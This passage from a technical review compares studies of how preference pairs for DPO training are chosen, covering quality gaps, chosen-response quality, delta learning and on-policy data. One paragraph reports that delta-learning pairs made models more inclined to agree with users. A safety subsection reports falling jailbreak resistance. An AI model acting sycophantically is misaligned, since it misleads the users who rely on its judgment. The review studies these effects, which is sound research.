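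Another criterion did beat arbitrary choice. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the sensitivity g of each pair, which is how its implicit margin changes with the model's parameters. For a pair with gradients ∇C and ∇R, this is β(∇C − ∇R). Under assumptions that hold only approximately for language models, they prove that the expected shortfall from the best possible policy is proportional, within constant factors, to

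(1/n) · tr(I · Σ⁻¹).

Here n is the number of labels, Σ is the average of g · gᵀ over the selected pairs, and I measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the model's output. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. With a single parameter, the expression becomes I divided by the product of n and the average of g². Doubling the sensitivity of the pairs then reduces the expression as much as using four times as many labels. With many parameters, the selected pairs must also cover every direction that affects the output, so picking the most sensitive ones is not enough.

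Han and colleagues tested this on GPT-2-large with film reviews, using 175 comparisons selected from 1,000. For the same amount of change from the reference model, training on the selected pairs produced more positive reviews than training on the first 175. They then trained Pythia-2.8B on a selected half or 60% of Anthropic's 160,800 dialogue pairs. GPT-4.1 compared the model's responses with the dataset's chosen ones, and it preferred the model's more often after training on selected pairs than after training on the same number of arbitrary pairs.

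These results don't contradict those of Oh and colleagues, who tested only one active method and applied it repeatedly during training. Han and colleagues selected all their pairs once, in advance, and aimed for coverage instead of large margins. Neither study used the quality gap to select pairs, so neither shows how wide the gap should be.

### Gap size, label noise, data volume and difficulty

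A wider gap usually makes the label more reliable and often makes the pair easier for the policy to separate, but requiring a minimum gap leaves fewer pairs. These effects don't always occur together. For example, a garbled answer and a fluent proof with one false step can both be far worse than a correct proof, and both labels can be certain, but the flawed proof will be much harder for the policy to distinguish from the correct one.

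The experiments that bear most directly on the gap differ in which of these effects they control for:

| Study | What varied | Same number of pairs | Label noise controlled | Difficulty separated from gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Positions of both responses | Yes | No | No |
| Tsai and colleagues | Minimum gap | No | No | No |
| Pang and colleagues, three subsets | Size of the gap | Yes | No | No |
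| Jin and colleagues | Gap with or without the DPO weight | Yes | No | Yes |

Pang and colleagues call small-gap pairs "difficult", which treats a judge's score as a measure of how hard a pair is for the policy. Xiao and colleagues' design is better for studying the gap because they used the same prompts throughout. Pang and colleagues' subsets contain different prompts, and some kinds of prompt may produce both small gaps and less useful training data.

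None of these studies shows whether DPO learns little from narrow-gap pairs because the responses are close in quality or because many of the labels are wrong. Removing pairs that a second scorer ranks the other way, as Djuhera and colleagues did, reduces label noise but probably also removes many narrow-gap pairs. A better test would be to have several accurate judges relabel a fixed number of narrow-gap pairs. If correcting the labels made these pairs as useful as wide-gap ones, noise would be the main problem, and a team with a more accurate judge could safely lower its minimum gap.

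## Whether the chosen response must be good or only better

A minimum quality gap ensures that the chosen response is better than the rejected one, but not that it is good. Scores of 9 and 7 give the same gap as scores of 4 and 2. Two 2025 papers disagree about how much this matters. Pan and colleagues argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result and that the rejected responses matter little. Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a consistent difference between the two responses can improve a model even when both are worse than the model's own. If so, a team can build useful pairs with two small models and no judge.

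### The argument for chosen quality

Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss on a given dataset. Write w(y) for the probability that response y appears as the chosen response and l(y) for the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two sides are independent, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [w(y) / l(y)]^(1/β).

Training therefore favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If β is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected responses, π₀ and l cancel, and the policy becomes w, the distribution of chosen responses, so the model writes exactly as well as the chosen responses.

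The formula also suggests why the quality of rejected responses might matter little. When a response is rare among the chosen ones, the ratio is usually small already, so replacing poor rejected responses with terrible ones has little effect. On this view, a wide quality gap between chosen and rejected responses helps mainly because teams create it by finding better chosen responses.

Pan and colleagues go further and call it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Their formula does not imply this. Take β = 1 and three kinds of response:

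| Kind | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Adequate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Poor | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The chosen responses here are worse than the model's own, since only 10% of them are excellent, compared with 20% of the model's. But excellent responses are five times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, so the best policy writes them more than half the time. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses would push the model's share of excellent responses down from 20% towards 10%.

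Another of their theorems states that DPO can't raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately, but the displacement experiments showed probability moving to responses outside the pairs. The main dispute is whether a model can learn from a comparison to write something better than either response, and this theorem assumes that it can't.

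#### When the current policy writes the rejected responses

The argument that the quality of chosen responses matters is clearest when those responses stay fixed and the current policy generates a new rejected response at every step. The average of ∇R over the policy's own samples is then zero, because probabilities add up to one. Suppose the policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a small change moves 0.01 from the second to the first. The first log-probability rises by about 0.01/0.7 and the second falls by about 0.01/0.3. These changes cancel when weighted by how often the policy generates each response.

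While margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the rejected responses have almost no effect on average. What remains is approximately

∇loss ≈ −(β/2) · average ∇C + (β²/4) · ∇D,

where D measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Apart from this penalty, the update is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

Pan and colleagues tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. When the chosen responses were the best available in UltraFeedback, fine-tuning on them raised the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, while online DPO raised it to 37.6%. The two methods scored within a point of each other on four other benchmarks.

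### Varying one side at a time

In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues gave each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. The table gives average reward scores in brackets. The last column averages scores on MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and IFEval (a test of following explicit instructions).

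| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best (−0.93) | Worst (−8.54) | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low (−4.90) | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium (−4.18) | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High (−3.22) | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the quality of the chosen response clearly matters more. Improving the chosen response from low to best adds 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst adds 2.9. On the other benchmarks, the same two changes add nearly equal amounts, 2.9 and 2.1 points. High-over-worst pairs even beat best-over-high pairs there, despite having weaker chosen responses. Much of the apparent advantage of better chosen responses therefore comes from AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares whole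 answers much as a reward model does.

Results on a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 support Pan and colleagues more strongly. The same two changes added 2.4 and 0.3 points on the other four benchmarks. Training on low over worst lowered the average on those benchmarks from 65.0 to 63.1, even though the chosen responses were better than the rejected ones. The drop came mainly from IFEval, where the score fell from 74.3 to 66.5.

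Another test kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average score gap between them from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval score from 31.6 to 33.0. In a second dataset, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised AlpacaEval from 28.4 to 29.2. Raising the average chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98, with almost the same gap, had a larger effect, raising AlpacaEval from 24.3 to 33.0. But the rejected responses improved by about as much as the chosen ones in that comparison, so it shows that better pairs help, but not whether the chosen or the rejected responses are responsible.

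#### High-scoring and low-scoring pairs

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found a similar effect with the same starting model. They collected responses from 17 models and used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score each response from 0 to 9. They then built datasets whose chosen responses scored at least 8, exactly 7, or at most 6, with the same distribution of score gaps in each.

The high-scoring pairs beat the low-scoring ones by 9.35 points on average, and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. But with the gap fixed, a pair scored 9 and 7 has a better rejected response than a pair scored 3 and 1, as well as a better chosen one. The low-scoring group may also contain more prompts that are unclear or too hard for most models.

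A typical team would also gain less than the difference between the two extremes. When He and colleagues added the high-score rule to a pipeline that already used moderate gaps, the average rose from 42.60 to 43.96.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between two responses the delta. They hypothesise that training on some pairs can improve a model beyond the quality of the chosen responses, even though fine-tuning on those responses alone would hurt it or leave it no better.

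The first test of this used a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per response.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards three headings, while DPO taught it that more headings were better, and it ended up turning almost every word into a heading. The pairs gave a direction of improvement but no stopping point, which is useful for correctness but harmful for style.

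The next two experiments measured general quality as an average over eight benchmarks. In one, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response generated by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. In the other, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own greedy responses as the chosen responses and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's as the rejected ones.

| Model trained | Chosen responses | Before | Fine-tuning on chosen | DPO |
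|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weaker models' | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weaker models' | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The gains from DPO are small, and the one in the last row could be noise. The difference between DPO and fine-tuning is much larger, at 5.0 and 8.4 points in the first two rows. Reversing the pairs in the last row lowered the average to 63.2.

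#### A full post-training run

In the largest test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, the finished version of the model that Pan and colleagues trained. The original recipe samples responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and uses GPT-4o to score them at a cost of about $10,000. For the replacement, Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used one small model to write every chosen response and a smaller one from the same family to write every rejected response, with no judge. Each score below is an average over 11 benchmarks.

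| Pairs | Chosen model's own score | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original ones. The result also held for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the small Qwen pair and to 54.8 with its developers' own preference data.

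The headline result is only partly a case of learning from weaker responses, because Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT overall and much better at competition mathematics, scoring 63.1 on MATH to Tülu's 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on MATH could partly be imitation. The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B are better evidence for this kind of learning. That model scores 66.2% on GSM8K, almost ten points below Tülu, yet training on its responses raised Tülu's score from 76.0% to 79.8%.

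Labelling by model size worked because the labels were usually right. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them for the best pair, and replacing them with GPT-4o's own labels gave an average of 62.9, about the same as before. The small models' faults may also have helped, because the pairs may have partly taught the trained model not to repeat itself. Qwen 2.5 0.5B's responses averaged 1,318 tokens, against 777 for the 1.5B model, probably because it sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

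#### A threshold for chosen quality

The quality of the chosen responses still mattered, up to a point. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT on all 21 pairings of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and took the best result for each model that wrote chosen responses. Gains were smallest when the 1.5B model wrote them, and grew little once the model writing them was about as strong as Tülu. Supervised fine-tuning helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and even the 72B model's responses helped less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model.

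Two pairings made Tülu worse, those in which responses from the 72B model were chosen over responses from the 32B or 14B model. These datasets had the strongest chosen responses available, so high-quality chosen responses were not sufficient for improvement either. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. Since even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own, lowering their probability may have discouraged good behaviour.

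### How two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is positive. Its accuracy depends only on how closely its weights point in the same direction as the true weights. When a student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's answers to a worse teacher's, training moves the student's weights, on average, along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's.

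Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 0):

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 80% |
| Better teacher | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 70% |
| Worse teacher | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 59% |

The difference between the teachers is (0.32, 0, −0.16). Adding three times this difference to the student's weights gives (1.76, 0.6, −0.48), which is 87% accurate. Copying the better teacher would have reduced accuracy to 70%. Both teachers have a large error in the third weight, and subtracting one teacher from the other removes most of it.

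This can fail. If the better teacher were (0.6, 0.8, 0), it would be just as accurate but would share the student's error in the second weight. The difference would then be (0.32, 0.8, −0.96), and training would make the student worse. The general condition for improvement is

(a_C − a_R) · (1 − a₀²) > a₀ · s.

Here a₀, a_C and a_R measure how well the student and the two teachers align with the true weights, and s is the overlap between the student's error and the difference between the teachers' errors. With thousands of weights, random errors rarely overlap much. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs help the student when there are more than 2,000 weights.

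The proof shows that learning from two weaker teachers is possible, but language models' errors are not random. Models trained on similar text may share errors. Two models from one family may also differ consistently in style, and more data doesn't average out that difference.

### Delta learning after Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, adopted delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes "high-contrast paired data" for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, and reports that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reasoning traces for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

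This use of the method differs from Geng and colleagues' weakest pairs because Qwen3-32B is a strong model. The method was attractive because comparisons could still help after imitating the chosen traces had stopped helping. But when the Instella developers used the dataset on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, accuracy fell below its level before DPO. They fixed this by turning off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks.

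It is unclear what a model learns from such traces. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that the correctness of the final answers did not explain the benefit for reasoning. Small subsets of pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality recovered much of the benefit, and the most reliable criterion was step coherence, or how well each step follows from the last.

#### When the source gives the label away

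In the most direct challenge to delta learning, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but built new datasets, each with responses from one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the new datasets lowered it by 0.14 on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data.

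Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models makes style a clue to the label. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_C of its responses and the rejected model in a share p_R. Guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

1/2 + |p_C − p_R| / 2.

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, guessing from bullet points which model wrote a response is right 75% of the time. With many source models, responses from a model that uses bullet points often are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the clue is weaker. Averages can also hide a clue. One model might use more headings than the other in mathematics and fewer in code, and the policy can learn both patterns. Huang and Goyal found similar damage to style in their experiments with fixed labels.

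Using more source models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested. This supports the explanation but suggests that the judge also helped.

These results limit Geng and colleagues' claim but don't refute it, because Curci and colleagues trained neither Tülu-3-8B-SFT nor OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Some of their pairs, such as OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-7B for a 1-billion-parameter model, also resemble the pairings that failed for Geng and colleagues, where both responses came from models much stronger than the one being trained.

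The unwanted difference can be in behaviour rather than style. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that delta-learning pairs can make a model more inclined to agree with users even when the prompts are unrelated to agreement. The results varied widely depending on which two models produced the responses and which model's responses were chosen.

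### The policy's own responses or other models'

The same problem arises when the policy generates one side of every pair. He and colleagues compared three datasets in which half the responses came from the policy and half from other models. The first row shows the policy before training, and the last column averages Arena-Hard, WildBench and LiveBench, three tests of general ability.

| Chosen | Rejected | Arena-Hard | Average |
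|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| Either source | The other source | 34.7 | 29.4 |
| Policy | Other models | 27.6 | 23.4 |
| Other models | Policy | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The model improved greatly when either its own or other models' responses could be chosen. When other models' responses were always chosen, it ended slightly below its starting point, even though those responses had high scores. He and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts and to training that constantly pushed the policy away from its own writing. Training on the stronger-preferred dataset in the CLAIR experiments, which always chose GPT-4-turbo's response over the policy's, also lowered scores.

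This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' online experiment, in which external responses were preferred to the policy's own at every step and the model did well. The results may differ because of when the policy wrote its responses. In online training, the rejected responses change with the policy, so their effects cancel on average. The rejected responses used by He and colleagues were low-scoring samples from the starting model. Training kept pushing the model away from that fixed set, so the effects did not cancel.

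Mixing in some on-policy responses can help. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their best-over-low pairs with pairs that matched the original chosen response against the policy's best response out of eight. The higher-scoring of the two became the chosen response. The AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, but the change had improved the rejected responses and some of the chosen ones as well as adding on-policy text. With weaker chosen responses, the reported gain was only 1.9 points. Its baseline seems to come from the wrong dataset, and using the matching one would reduce the gain to 1.0.

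#### Safety training

The best sources of responses may differ for safety and general ability. *More is Less* (2025) finds that training on safety pairs made models most resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) when the models had generated the responses themselves. Pairs with responses from people or other models worked less well. Always using a stronger model's response as the chosen one harmed safety most, although general abilities barely changed. Training loss fell quickly when the model had written only one of the two responses, which is consistent with the model learning to recognise the source instead of the unsafe content.

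This is compatible with Curci and colleagues' argument for using many sources, because they compared a varied pool with one fixed pair of outside models, whereas *More is Less* compares outside responses with the policy's own. A mixed pool can also leave a strong clue to which response was chosen if one model usually wins. On-policy pairs don't guarantee safety either, as Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed.

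Model size is also a poor guide to which response is safer. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.6 on jailbreak resistance and the smaller 1.5B model scores 71.1, so choosing the larger model's responses favours the less resistant model. After Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on those pairs, its resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts probably caused part of the drop.

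### The case for better rejected responses

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, argue that the rejected response should also be reasonably good. A pair soon loses its weight if the rejected response is terrible, but it stays informative for longer if that response is plausible and has a real flaw.

One method improves the prompts. If either of two sampled responses scores below a threshold, GPT-4o identifies what is unclear or missing in the prompt and rewrites it, and the policy answers again. With DPO, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 11.90 to 18.78 and Mistral-7B's from 12.95 to 14.60.

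Rewriting a prompt changes both responses and the task itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected response. Pan and colleagues did isolate it, and found that better rejected responses slightly lowered the UltraFeedback scores. The argument could still hold for broken responses, because replacing the lowest response in Xiao and colleagues' large pools with a somewhat better one helped a lot.

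### Whether the claims conflict

The starting model can't explain the disagreement, because Pan, Geng and He and their colleagues all used Tülu-3-8B-SFT for their main experiments. What they varied was different:

| Study | How chosen quality varied | What stayed fixed | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Rank among five responses to a prompt | The other side of the pair, or the gap | AlpacaEval |
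| Geng and colleagues | Size of the model that wrote it | Prompts and labelling by size | Average of 11 benchmarks |
| He and colleagues | Judge's score, from at most 6 to at least 8 | Distribution of gaps | Average of six benchmarks |

Much of the evidence fits a rule that chosen responses must not be far below the student's level and must be enough better than the rejected ones to give a clear direction. Even Pan and colleagues' low-over-worst pairs from UltraFeedback doubled the AlpacaEval score, and Geng and colleagues found smaller gains when the model that produced the chosen responses was much weaker than the student. Open Assistant 2's low-over-worst pairs might have done harm because their chosen responses were too far below the student's level, but Pan and colleagues do not report how Tülu's own typical responses score on the same scale.

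Two disagreements remain. Geng and colleagues found that gains level off once the chosen responses are as good as the student's own, while in Pan and colleagues' experiment AlpacaEval scores kept rising as the chosen responses improved, up to the best ones. The different benchmarks may explain this. The other disagreement is whether the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the student can become. The evidence favours Geng and colleagues' view that it doesn't, since Tülu improved on GSM8K after training on responses from a model that scored almost ten points lower than it did on that benchmark.

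A decisive experiment would vary the quality of the chosen response, relative to the student's level, independently of the gap between chosen and rejected. One model weaker than the student and one stronger would each write many responses to the same prompts. Several judges would then select pairs whose chosen responses are below, at or above the student's level, with both narrow and wide gaps at each level. Both responses in a pair would come from the same model, so that the student could not learn to tell chosen from rejected by which model wrote them. Every dataset would have the same number of pairs and equally reliable labels, and a control run would fine-tune the student on the chosen responses alone.

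The most informative experiment would compare weak chosen responses that are much better than their rejected pairs with strong chosen responses that are only slightly better than theirs. If Pan and colleagues are right, the strong responses should work better. If Geng and colleagues are right, the weak ones should, unless they are far below the student's own level. Repeating the experiment with a stronger student would show whether this threshold rises with the student's ability, as Geng and colleagues' account implies, or whether better chosen responses help by the same amount regardless of its ability.
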